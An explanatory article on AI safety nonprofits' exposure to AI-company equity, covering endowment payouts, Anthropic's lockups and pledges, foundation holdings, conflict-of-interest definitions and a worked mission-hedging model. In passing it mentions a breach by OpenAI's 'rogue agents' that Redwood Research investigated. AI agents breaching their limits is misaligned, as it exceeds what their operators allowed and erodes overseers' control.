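# AI-company equity in the endowments of AI safety organizations

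## What is an endowment, and how can it give a safety organization a stake in AI companies?

AI safety organizations are nonprofits that study, evaluate or campaign about the dangers of advanced AI, or that fund others to do so. Some own equity (part of a company, usually as shares) in frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others own none but rely on grants from people and foundations that do, so in both cases the money available for safety work grows when the AI industry does well.

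Critics object that a safety organization with AI shares has a financial interest in the industry it watches. Defenders reply that AI shares gain value in the scenarios where AI advances fastest, which is also when safety work most needs money. The argument has become less academic now that the developers are going public. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expected the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organizations, and Anthropic listed the following month.

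### How an endowment pays for work

An endowment is a fund that an organization invests and draws on slowly. *Divesting University Endowments* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2026) describes a university's endowment as the assets the university holds mainly for investment, a portion of which it spends each year on its charitable mission. This includes money set aside for scholarships but not classroom buildings. Most of the figures here come from universities because they publish a lot of data on their endowments, but the arithmetic is the same for any nonprofit.

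A safety organization with a $100 million endowment that pays out 5% a year has an annual budget of $5 million, enough to employ 25 people at $200,000 each. If the investments earn 5% a year after inflation and costs, the organization can keep spending at that level indefinitely. A 5% payout is realistic. Cambridge Associates' *Spending Policies and Practices* (2026) reports that 5% was the most common target, used by 45% of 195 institutions, and the *2025 NACUBO-Commonfund Study of Endowments* reports that the average rate institutions actually spent in fiscal 2025 was 4.9%.

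If the investments lose 40% of their value, 5% of the remaining $60 million is $3 million, and ten of the 25 people have to go. Most endowments make such cuts more gradual by applying the percentage to an average of several years' values, which gives the organization time to plan. With a three-year average and no recovery in the market, the budget would still fall to $4.33 million in the first year, $3.67 million in the second and $3 million in the third.

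An organization could avoid cutting its budget when markets fall by spending more than 5% of its endowment until they recover. Economists give smoothing over bad years as one reason to have an endowment. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff list two others, saving for later generations and independence from short-run political pressure, and conclude that an endowment ought to hedge against long-run risks to the institution's work. In practice, universities smooth their spending poorly. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff cite research by Jeffrey Brown and colleagues, who found that universities on average spend more from their endowments in good times and less in bad ones, probably because managers dislike watching the fund shrink.

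The people an endowment pays therefore have a stake in what it owns. If $20 million of the $100 million is in one frontier developer's shares and the share price halves, the endowment drops to $90 million and the yearly budget to $4.5 million. If the price triples instead, the endowment grows to $140 million and the budget to $7 million. Each dollar gained or lost on the shares permanently raises or lowers the yearly budget by five cents.

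### Shares, listings and lockups

A share is part ownership of a company. While the company is private, its shares have few buyers, and the best guide to their price may be what investors paid in the last funding round. An initial public offering (IPO) lists the shares on a stock market, where anyone can buy them and their price changes by the minute.

Insiders usually cannot sell their shares immediately after a company's stock market listing. A lockup agreement stops employees, their friends and family, and large shareholders from selling for a set period, most often 180 days, according to *Initial public offerings lockup agreements* from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC also warns that the share price may drop as the end of the lockup approaches, because traders expect a wave of selling.

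Anthropic chose to release its shares from lockup in stages. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the offering covered only about 8.4% of the company. Directors, officers, staff and consultants other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Four further blocks of 303 to 353 million shares become available for sale between mid-December and early February, then 1.7 billion after the annual results, with more over the following year. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 on 20 November, a fall of about a fifth within days. A charity with a million locked-up shares would have lost $23 million on paper in that time, and could not have sold any to limit the loss or pay salaries.

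### Private foundations and donor-advised funds

Wealth from shares often passes through a charity before it reaches researchers. American tax law divides charities into public charities and private foundations. According to the IRS, the US tax authority, public charities typically raise money from many sources, while private foundations typically have one major source, such as a family or a company, and mostly make grants.

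A private foundation must spend roughly 5% of its endowment each year on charitable purposes. In an example from the Council on Foundations' *Calculating the Five Percent Payout*, a foundation with average assets of $1 million deducts 1.5% for operating cash, takes 5% of the remaining $985,000, and subtracts $1,000 of tax already paid, which leaves a minimum of $48,250. A foundation that falls short owes a penalty of 30% of the shortfall. The calculation uses the average market value over twelve months, so the minimum for a foundation with a lot of AI shares rises after a good year for AI and falls after a bad one.

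A donor-advised fund is simpler to set up. The donor transfers cash or shares to an account at a sponsoring charity and takes the tax deduction immediately. The gift is irrevocable (National Center for Family Philanthropy, *What are donor-advised funds?*). The sponsor then has legal control of the assets, but the donor can still advise on who receives the money and how the sponsor should invest it until then (IRS, *Donor advised funds*).

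Such an account separates private wealth from influence over grants, which normally go together. An engineer who puts Anthropic shares into one no longer gets richer when the price rises, but the account the engineer advises on does grow, and the engineer may still recommend that the sponsor keep the shares. Whether the engineer still has "a stake in Anthropic" depends on whether the phrase refers to wealth or influence.

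### Four levels of exposure

AI equity can reach a safety organization at four levels, and the organization's control over them varies a great deal.

A safety organization has the most control over AI-company shares in its own endowment. Its board can sell them, subject to any lockup and to conditions that donors attached to their gifts. But few endowments pick their own stocks. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff found that MIT uses 200 outside investment managers, and that Yale's latest filing disclosed about $2 million of directly held public securities in an endowment of $44.1 billion. NACUBO and Commonfund report that more than half of smaller institutions, those with endowments of $51 million to $500 million, use an outsourced chief investment officer. A safety organization that invests this way may own stakes in several AI companies without its board having decided to. It can still instruct its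 managers to avoid those companies, or move to managers who will, at some cost.

A safety organization can also be exposed to AI companies through its funder's portfolio. It cannot tell a foundation what to own, though it can ask, look for other funders, or turn the grant down. This exposure may well be larger than any in its own accounts. Imagine an organization that owns no shares but gets 70% of its income from one foundation, half of whose assets are AI shares. If those shares halve, the foundation loses a quarter of its wealth, and if it cuts all grants in proportion, the organization loses 17.5% of its income. The organization in the earlier example, with a fifth of its endowment in a single developer, lost 10% of its endowment in the same crash. A real foundation might protect its safety grants and cut elsewhere, so the link is looser than this example suggests. Such dependence already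 exists. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a breach by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of such money is waiting on the AI listings.

A safety organization can have a stake in AI companies through its donors' wealth. Founders and employees of these companies may give directly or through donor-advised funds. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, and that nonprofits are already preparing for the money. An organization can decide which gifts to accept, and it can usually sell donated shares once any lockup allows. It has no say over wealth that donors have not yet given, yet the hope of a gift can affect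 its behaviour without appearing in any accounts. Donors can also add a second pressure, because those who work at an AI company may react to what the organization publishes about them, while the company's share price does not.

An AI safety organization's staff and directors may personally own shares in AI companies. A researcher who used to work at a frontier developer, for example, may have left with shares worth more than a lifetime's salary in the nonprofit sector. The organization cannot sell these shares because they belong to the researcher. But it can set terms of employment, such as asking people to disclose their holdings, keeping them off certain projects, or making a sale a condition of the job. A rise in the share price does not add to the organization's budget.

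### Conflict of interest, and how it differs from bias

The vocabulary for the critics' complaint comes mostly from medicine, where researchers have long taken money from the companies whose drugs they test. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances in which a secondary interest risks unduly influencing judgements about a primary one. A safety organization's primary interest is understanding the dangers of AI accurately and acting on them, and its secondary interest is the value of its shares or its next grant. Everyone has secondary interests, and they are not wrong in themselves. Policies concentrate on money largely because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition or friendship.

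Under this definition, a conflict is a situation that exists whether or not anybody gives in to it, while bias is a conclusion that the secondary interest has actually shifted. Evaluators at the organization with $20 million in one developer might find a serious flaw in that developer's newest model and expect publication to lower the share price by 10%. Publishing would then cost the endowment $2 million and the budget $100,000 a year, or half a researcher. The conflict began when the organization acquired the shares, but bias appears only if the report is milder, later or narrower than the one the same people would have produced without them. An outsider can discover the conflict by reading the accounts, but discovering bias would require comparing the report with that unwritten version.

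The National Academies reject the argument that critics should judge the work instead of the finances, which people accused of a conflict of interest tend to make because they hear an accusation of bias. Outsiders can rarely establish motives. Many people who rely on a judgement cannot check it, and those who can may do so only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close, so whether people accept them depends on trust. Even a sound conclusion may fail to persuade if it comes from someone with money at stake. How far this applies to AI safety surely depends on the work. Anyone with the skill can rerun a published experiment, but the public has little except the tester's word to go on when a test of an unreleased model is confidential.

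According to the National Academies' *Institutional Conflicts of Interest*, an institutional conflict of interest arises from the finances of an organization or its senior officials. In one of its cases, reporters revealed in 2005 that the Cleveland Clinic and its chief executive both had undisclosed financial interests in a medical device firm while the hospital's surgeons were using and promoting the firm's heart surgery device.

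A safety organization's own AI shares clearly fit this definition, and so do its director's. A junior researcher's shares create an individual conflict. The funder's portfolio is harder to classify. The National Academies count gifts and grants from companies as a possible source of institutional conflict, but a foundation that owns shares in a company is separate from that company and may want it criticized. The safety organization still has a secondary interest in the foundation's continued ability to fund it, though the influence is less direct because it passes through the foundation's wealth and then its choice of grants.

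Whether a stake in AI companies is worth having depends on whether it helps the organization's mission and whether it distorts its work. A stake can help the mission by supplying more money when the money can do more good, an approach called mission hedging, which the economist Brigitte Roth Tran proposed for foundations. The American Economic Association's *Mission insurance* (2019) gives the example of an anti-smoking foundation that buys tobacco shares so that it has more to spend when tobacco companies are doing well. A stake can distort the work by changing what the organization studies, concludes or is willing to publish. A researcher's private shares can hardly help the mission, because the gains never reach the organization's budget, but they can distort the work. Shares in the endowment can do both, so the board has to weigh the benefit to the mission against the distortion.

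## Which safety organizations and funders hold AI-company equity today?

Funders and donors own nearly all the AI-company equity in this field that outsiders can trace. The organizations that do the research, testing and campaigning appear to own very little directly, but many depend on grants from people who own a lot.

Anthropic's share price has moved sharply since the listing, so all Anthropic figures below use the closing price on 23 November 2026, which *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reported as $87.64. OpenAI has no market price yet, so its figure comes from a private valuation in October.

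| Holder | Holding or promise | Value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | about $130 billion |
| Anthropic's seven founders | pledge of about 1.35 billion shares | about $118 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million shares | about $74 billion |
| Anthropic employees | pledges plus company match, about 800 million shares | about $70 billion |
| Nonprofit chosen by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | undisclosed | "billions"; about $11.5 billion if a critic's figure is right |
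| Jaan Tallinn | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network, Nathan Cummings Foundation | small stakes that cost $7.5 million | undisclosed |

### Operating organizations

There is no public evidence that any organization that mainly does AI safety research, testing or campaigning has bought shares in a frontier developer for its own endowment. Many have no large endowment to invest; Redwood Research, for instance, is funded by a grant.

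This evidence is weak because the tax forms would not reveal such shares. Private foundations must attach a schedule of their investments to their return, Form 990-PF. Research and campaigning groups are mostly public charities and file Form 990, which asks for the total value of their publicly traded securities but not the companies' names. Organizations that own index funds will soon hold more AI-company equity without choosing it. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December. Funds that track the index will then have to buy its shares.

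The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and makes grants, has an endowment that began with a large gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who has no role in the institute's decisions. According to the institute's *Finances*, it spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities. It raised little money that year and covered the gap from the endowment. Sustaining that spending at a 5% payout would take more than $900 million, so the endowment is either very large or shrinking.

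The institute refuses donations from AI companies, but its finances page does not list the endowment's investments. A Form 990 would add only totals by asset type. The institute could own AI shares through ordinary stock funds, or it could own none.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has the largest holding in the field. Olson put its 26% stake at about $130 billion in October, which implies that the whole company is worth $500 billion. Each $100 billion change in OpenAI's valuation changes the foundation's wealth by $26 billion. This is a single-developer stake, meaning that its value depends mainly on one frontier developer.

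The foundation also has the unusual power to appoint OpenAI's board. If it thought a model was too dangerous to release, it could in principle replace directors who disagreed, but this would probably lower the value of its own endowment. That conflict is much more direct than any grantee faces.

So far the foundation spends little compared with what it owns. It plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That is less than 1% of its stake, whereas a 5% payout would be $6.5 billion. Some caution is understandable while the shares have no public market. Not all of the $1 billion is for safety, since the foundation also works on using AI to prevent disease.

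### Good Ventures and the missing nonprofit

For safety organizations, the portfolio that matters most is probably that of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In 2011 they launched a foundation, Good Ventures, to give away his Facebook fortune. Their main grantmaking organization is Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient has itself conceded that it holds a concentrated share of philanthropic funding for AI safety, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

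Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and served as a non-voting observer on its board. A spokesman for Moskovitz and Tuna told the New York Times that they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it, but he declined to name the nonprofit. The article, which Jacobine (2026) reposted as *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, put the stake's value at "billions" and gave no share count.

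The more exact figure, roughly $7 billion, comes from a critic. Bass (2026) wrote in a September post on X that the shares went to Good Ventures Foundation and make up most of its portfolio. Bass valued them at $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Bass uses these numbers to accuse the safety groups that Good Ventures funds of depending on Anthropic, but the numbers can be checked separately from the accusation.

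The available tax data end too early to settle them. The latest year in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* ended in June 2024, before the transfer. The foundation had total assets of $7.94 billion at that point. The previous year's filing, Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation*, divides assets of $5.86 billion into broad classes, including $2.41 billion of corporate stock and $2.34 billion of "other" investments. If the foundation received the shares, its return for the year to June 2025 has to include them in its assets.

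Bass's claim about the portfolio is at least arithmetically plausible. Adding $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares to the portfolio's June 2024 value of $7.94 billion, with nothing else changed, makes the shares 49% of the total. The listing has since raised the share price. Shortly before the listing, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the seven founders' stock at about $99 billion at the latest private price, and *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put their holdings at about 240 million shares each. These figures imply a private price of about $59 a share. If Bass used that price, the $7.7 billion represents about 131 million shares. Those shares were worth $11.5 billion on 23 November and would make up 59% of the same portfolio.

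None of this shows that Good Ventures holds the shares. If it does, the field's main funder closely resembles the earlier example of a foundation with half its assets in AI shares. The exposure would still be recent, because the Facebook fortune paid for the overwhelming majority of Coefficient's grants to date. A comparison Transformer made in March suggests that Moskovitz also has personal wealth of around $10 billion, which he could use to make up for losses at the foundation.

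### Smaller foundations

Some foundations were able to buy Anthropic shares in 2024 because the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX had to sell its stake. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reports that the Ford Foundation committed $5 million, the Omidyar Network $1.5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million. Together they bought just under 250,000 shares, less than 1% of the $884 million sale.

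The $22 million obtained by multiplying 250,000 shares by $87.64 is almost certainly far too low, because Anthropic must have split its shares since the FTX sale. The three paid about $30 a share in that sale. At that price, the roughly 16.9 billion shares Anthropic has now would have made it worth some $500 billion in 2024, more than the $380 billion at which it raised money in February 2026. These stakes are probably worth many times their cost, but $5 million was only about 0.03% of Ford's $16 billion when it invested.

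Macroscopic Ventures is a nonprofit that funds work on risks from advanced AI and also invests. It took part in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 under an earlier name, the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Anthropic's announcement of the round did not include the size of the nonprofit's investment.

### Anthropic's three promises

Anthropic, its staff and its founders have each promised shares to charity, and the promises differ a lot in how firm they are.

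Anthropic announced its own contribution, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, on 18 October. The fund received 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, worth about $74 billion. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the fund as a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, and says the company chose this form over a charity because it is more flexible. The 5% minimum payout for private foundations therefore does not apply, and Anthropic has not announced a timetable for spending. It has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving.

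The fund is also unusually sensitive to the share price because Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to it for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch report that the baseline is the $83 offer price, so the first addition could come at $124.50. At that price the fund's existing shares would be worth $105 billion and the extra 2% another $42 billion. A 42% rise in the share price would roughly double the fund if the board chose to add the shares.

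It is not yet known how much of the fund will reach safety organizations. Anthropic mentioned large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people as possible uses, and its main example was helping workers displaced by AI. Research relevant to AI safety stays inside the company, which considers it commercially valuable as well as publicly useful.

Employees' pledges are further along. About half the staff take part in a donation programme in which Anthropic matches pledged shares 3-for-1 for longer-serving employees and 1-for-1 for newer ones. A long-serving engineer who pledges 10,000 shares, worth $876,400, therefore sends about $3.5 million to charity, including the match. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged $23 billion and that the match would add $53 billion, at $95 a share. At $87.64, those sums are about $21 billion and $49 billion. The ratio between them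 suggests that roughly two thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher match, so longer-serving employees would direct most of the money.

The founders' pledge is the largest of the three and the easiest to abandon. All seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which comes to about $17 billion each and $118 billion in total. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that Coefficient has directed about $8 billion since 2014, so the pledge is almost 15 times as large. But Anthropic's listing documents describe the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and the founders have not settled the amounts, timing or recipients. At the last private price, a month before the listing, the same pledge was worth about $79 billion, so the listing raised its value by nearly $40 billion.

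Lockups delay all of this. Most holders face restrictions that last up to 180 days, until 17 May 2027, but could end sooner, after the company's first-quarter results. The founders' restrictions last up to 365 days, until 18 November 2027, though they may be able to sell some shares around the 180-day mark. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock before the spring. They may then put the shares into donor-advised funds, which have no minimum payout, so working charities could wait considerably longer for the money.

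Anthropic's staff seem likely to favour safety work. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has written that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review it from outside. Transformer found in March that possible recipients had very different rules about accepting money from the AI industry. METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from the companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published conflict-of-interest policy on gifts from frontier developers' staff.

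### Jaan Tallinn and other individuals

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype, has funded AI safety work for years and was an early investor in Anthropic. Dario Amodei, now the company's chief executive, approached him in early 2021 while looking for investors, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire", 2026). The size of Tallinn's stake can't be inferred from his becoming a billionaire, because he already had other wealth.

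Much of Tallinn's giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes reviews of grant applications and advises him and a few other donors on which to fund. The groups it supports are therefore exposed to Anthropic through Tallinn's personal wealth.

Tallinn is also one of the Future of Life Institute's five directors. The institute refuses money from Anthropic, but he made a fortune from Anthropic shares. Under the National Academies' definition, this can be an institutional conflict of interest. The institute says he takes part in decisions under the same conflict-of-interest policy as every other director.

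Tallinn has attacked the business despite his stake in it. In December he told the BBC that the process of AI helping to build more AI "needs to stop", and called for a halt to training, as Dina reported. Moskovitz has also said that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. But both men are billionaires who could lose their entire stakes and remain rich, so their outspokenness is little evidence of how a nonprofit with a payroll to meet would behave.

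There is almost no public information about equity held by lower-ranking staff. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, and some of the former employees may well work at safety organizations now. Their employers can ask whether they kept their shares, but outsiders would find out only if the employers published the answer.

### How much money could this become?

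The most widely quoted estimate comes from Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. In a May 2026 essay, she put the combined charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at roughly $370 billion. If the owners paid out 10% a year, that would add about $37 billion to annual giving. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, has used a similar figure, $40 billion, which The Next Web describes as essentially her model restated.

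Her estimate of assets has held up reasonably well. Her three groups come to about $318 billion at the prices used here, and the Public Benefit Fund, which did not exist when she wrote, brings the total to $392 billion. But nearly a third of that total is the founders' pledge, which they can revoke.

The 10% payout looks much less reliable. It is twice the legal minimum for private foundations, and donor-advised funds have no minimum. At 5%, the yearly sum falls to $18.5 billion. If every holder spent as slowly as the OpenAI Foundation plans to in 2026, it would be under $3 billion. Ransohoff also noted that giving could approach $100 billion a year if valuations doubled and payout rates rose. Even with assets doubled to $740 billion, reaching $100 billion would require a payout of about 13.5%.

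Ransohoff's figure of $37 billion a year covers all causes, and much of the money will surely go to global health, animal welfare and other work unrelated to AI. But even a small share would noticeably increase funding for AI safety. Coefficient expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, half of it to global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. If 3% of Ransohoff's figure went to safety, that would be $1.1 billion a year, slightly more than Coefficient expects to give to everything else it funds, including AI safety.

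## How does mission hedging work?

Nearly all the large holders of AI-company equity will have more to give away if the industry thrives and less if it fails. The argument for mission hedging is that a charity can have good reason to want this. Mission hedging can make the endowment itself riskier, whereas an ordinary hedge protects an investor against losses in the rest of the portfolio.

Roth Tran (2015), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, formally modeled how an endowment should treat a company whose activities it makes grants to oppose. The usual options were to divest, which means selling the shares or refusing to buy them, or to disregard the company's conduct and invest for the best return. She added a third, doubling down, which means owning more of the company than an ordinary investor would. The 2015 draft concluded that endowments fighting lung cancer or global warming "should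 skew investment" toward tobacco or fossil fuel companies unless the expected returns were too low. Roth Tran (2017) softened this to say that they "may benefit" from doing so, and the published 2019 version keeps the "may".

### The model step by step

A charity wants to reduce some harmful activity, such as smoking, and divides its endowment among investments. Then an event outside its control, such as a government weakening its limits on tobacco advertising, changes both the amount of smoking and the value of the investments. The charity spends whatever the endowment is now worth on reducing smoking, and the less smoking remains, the better it has done.

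In symbols, the charity picks the portfolio that maximizes E{U[y(a₁, b₁)]}, where a₁ is the value of the endowment and b₁ is the amount of smoking, both after the shock. The function y gives the smoking that remains once the charity has spent its money, U measures how good the charity considers that result, and E is the probability-weighted average over all possible futures.

Now suppose the charity moves a little money from an ordinary investment, k, to tobacco shares, j. The central formula gives the effect on the charity's expected success:

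dE[U]/dαⱼ = a₀ × Cov(Uₐ, rⱼ − rₖ) + a₀ × E[Uₐ] × E[rⱼ − rₖ]

- αⱼ is the fraction of the endowment in tobacco shares, so the left-hand side is the gain from raising that fraction slightly.
- a₀ is the endowment at the start.
- rⱼ and rₖ are the returns on the tobacco shares and on the ordinary investment.
- Uₐ is the good that one more dollar would do for the charity's mission. It differs from one future to another.
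- Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be above their averages at the same time.

The term containing E[rⱼ − rₖ] reflects ordinary investing, where shares that return more on average are better to own. The covariance term is the hedge, and it is positive if tobacco shares tend to do well in the futures where the charity's dollars do the most good. In that case, the charity gains by owning more tobacco shares even when they return no more on average than other investments.

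For the covariance to be positive, the company has to prosper when the harm grows, and an extra dollar has to achieve more when the harm is large. Roth Tran gives two reasons why it might. A charity's methods may work in proportion to the problem. If an advertising campaign persuades 1% of smokers to quit, it reaches 100,000 people in a country with 10 million smokers and 200,000 in a country with 20 million, for the same money. Alternatively, each further unit of harm may be worse than the one before, as when a species loses the last of its habitat. If neither holds, a dollar does the same good in every future and there is nothing to hedge. (Both working papers print two of the conditions on the shape of U with the sign reversed, so that every extra dollar would be worth more than the last. Her prose and examples describe the opposite, so this is almost certainly a slip.)

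*Mission correlation, more than just hedging* points out that the gain from mission hedging comes from having money when it achieves the most per dollar, and that such times may be good or bad for the world overall. Owning whatever does well when the world goes badly is therefore not quite the right strategy. A problem can also become so severe that money no longer helps, in which case extra funds in the worst futures achieve little.

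### When to divest, disregard or double down

Roth Tran then uses the capital asset pricing model, a standard model of share returns, to split the covariance into two parts. One comes from the part of a share's return that moves with the whole stock market, and the other from the part specific to the company. Most investors diversify away company-specific risk because it brings them no extra return. A mission hedger may want that risk, because news that is good only for tobacco companies is probably the best signal that an anti-smoking charity will have more work to do.

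She also adds three costs that the basic model leaves out, which gives six trade-offs.

| Trade-off | What it measures | When it favours owning the company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Average return compared with other investments | The company's shares return more |
| Market risk | Link between the charity's needs and the whole stock market | Needs rise in booms and the shares follow the market closely |
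| Company-specific risk | Link between the charity's needs and the company's own fortunes | Needs rise when the company does well |
| Fundraising | Donations lost because of the holding | Never |
| Direct effect | Extra harm the company does because the charity invested | Never |
| Distaste | Discomfort of owning the shares | Never |

In her account, charities that divest consider everything except company-specific risk, and charities that disregard the company's conduct consider only expected return and market risk. Both therefore own too little of a company whose profits rise and fall with the charity's needs.

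Doubling down is right when the company-specific link is strong enough to outweigh the costs. Disregarding the company is right when there is no such link and the costs are negligible. Divesting is right when the shares have poor prospects, when donors would leave, or when the investment would enable more harm. It can also be right for an institution with a broad mission. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that she was not arguing against divestment in general, and the article gives universities as an example because oil shares would not hedge their work, which has little to do with climate change.

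Other economists have reached the central result in different ways. *Asset Prices and Portfolios with Externalities* (Baker, Hollifield and Osambela, 2022) found that elementary portfolio theory implies environmentalists should hold more shares in polluting firms than other investors do, but also found reasons for them to hold less, including a dislike of owning polluters. In the model of Sauzet and Zerbib (2024), green investors hold more of the polluting companies because those shares protect them when green goods become expensive. The logic of the hedge is therefore sound, but it doesn't settle how large the hedge should be for any actual charity.

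### What evidence did Roth Tran examine?

Roth Tran reviewed research on the costs of mission hedging but did not measure the benefit. She left the covariance between a charity's needs and a company's returns for future work, and her evidence does not show that the two are strongly linked in tobacco, oil or any other industry. She does show that several common objections are weaker than they seem, at least for large private foundations.

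Objectors worry that buying shares helps the company. Roth Tran cites a model by Heinkel and colleagues in which green investors had to make up at least 20% of the investment in a polluting firm for their withdrawal to make it clean up. The foundations that had joined a fossil fuel divestment campaign had average assets of about $116 million, a tiny amount compared with companies worth many billions. Studies of the boycott of companies doing business in apartheid South Africa disagree about whether it affected share prices. This evidence concerns shares that investors buy from each other on a stock market, not money put into a start-up.

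On fundraising, she found from the 2011 tax returns of 81,669 private foundations that 64% received no donations that year, and only about 31% received donations worth more than 5% of their spending. The Gates Foundation kept its investment approach after a twelve-article exposé in the Los Angeles Times. This evidence is reassuring for a funder such as Good Ventures, but it has little bearing on the organizations Good Ventures funds, most of which depend on donations and would have to explain the shares to their donors.

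The evidence on returns is mixed. Hong and Kacperczyk found that tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares had higher expected returns than comparable shares, apparently because many institutions avoid them, which keeps their prices down. Mission hedging with such shares would therefore raise an organization's expected returns. But investors are not avoiding AI companies in the same way, so a safety organization should not count on the same extra return. Roth Tran herself warns that divestment could be the better choice when companies have poor prospects, as coal companies did when she wrote.

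She treats distaste partly as a management problem. Smith and Smith found that university investment committees were more likely to invest on social grounds if they were large or had few investment professionals, which suggests that some divestment serves committee members more than the institution. She also relies on the philosopher William Irvine's principle that enabling others to do wrong is itself wrong unless refusing would have even worse consequences. A charity passes this test if it does more good with the profits than its investment does harm.

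Staff who know that their salaries depend on a company's shares might work less hard against that company. For a safety organization, this is the core of the conflict-of-interest objection, but it appears only in a footnote and not among the six trade-offs.

### An illustration with two futures

The numbers in this example are invented to show the mechanism. A safety organization has an endowment of 100, which it will spend after finding out whether AI progress is fast or slow. Fast and slow progress are equally likely. AI shares return +60% if progress is fast and −60% if it is slow, so their average return is zero. The alternative investment always returns zero.

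The value of safety work is logarithmic in spending, so each doubling of the budget adds the same value, and the first dollars do the most good. At any given budget, an extra dollar adds three times as much value if progress is fast.

Let x be the share of the endowment in AI shares. The budget is 100(1 + 0.6x) if progress is fast and 100(1 − 0.6x) if it is slow, so the expected value of the work is:

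½ × 3 ln[100(1 + 0.6x)] + ½ × ln[100(1 − 0.6x)]

At the best x, a slightly larger holding gains as much in the fast case as it loses in the slow case. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

3 × 0.6/(1 + 0.6x) = 0.6/(1 − 0.6x)

Dividing both sides by 0.6 and multiplying out leaves 3 − 1.8x = 1 + 0.6x, so 2.4x = 2 and x = 0.833. The organization should put 83% of its endowment in AI shares, which gives it a budget of 150 if progress is fast and 50 if it is slow. It then has three times as much money in the case where money matters three times as much. An extra dollar is worth 3/150 in the fast case and 1/50 in the slow case. These are equal, so the organization can't gain by changing the split.

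Roth Tran's formula gives the same answer. With no AI shares, an extra dollar is worth 0.03 in the fast case and 0.01 in the slow case. The covariance between this value and the return on AI shares is ½(0.03 × 0.6 − 0.01 × 0.6) = 0.006, which is positive, so the organization should buy some. As it buys more, the value of an extra dollar in the fast case moves closer to its value in the slow case, and the covariance reaches zero when AI shares make up 83% of the endowment.

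The hedge is worth about as much as a 14% larger endowment. Hedging raises the expected value by ½(3 ln 1.5 + ln 0.5), or about 0.262. Without a hedge, multiplying the endowment by k raises the expected value by 2 ln k, which equals 0.262 when k is about 1.14.

If a dollar matters equally in both cases, the 3 disappears and the expected value depends on ½ ln(1 − 0.36x²), which is highest when x is zero. The organization should then own no shares, because they add risk with no compensating benefit.

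| Share in AI | Budget if fast | Budget if slow | Worth, if need is 3 times greater when fast | Worth, if need is equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 112 | 88 | +5.4% | −0.7% |
| 40% | 124 | 76 | +9.7% | −2.9% |
| 83% | 150 | 50 | +14.0% | −13.4% |
| 100% | 160 | 40 | +13.1% | −20.0% |

The last two columns give the change in endowment that would be just as good or bad for the organization as the holding. An organization that is unsure about its future needs can choose a holding between zero and 83%. A 40% holding provides more than two thirds of the benefit of the 83% holding if the organization is right about its needs, and does about a fifth as much harm if it is wrong.

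The best holding also depends heavily on the assumption that need is three times greater in the fast case. If need is n times greater and the shares rise or fall by a fraction s, the best holding is (n − 1)/[(n + 1)s] of the endowment. With the same shares, a factor of 1.5 gives 33% and a factor of 2 gives 56%. With a factor of 10, the organization would want to borrow to buy more shares than its endowment could pay for.

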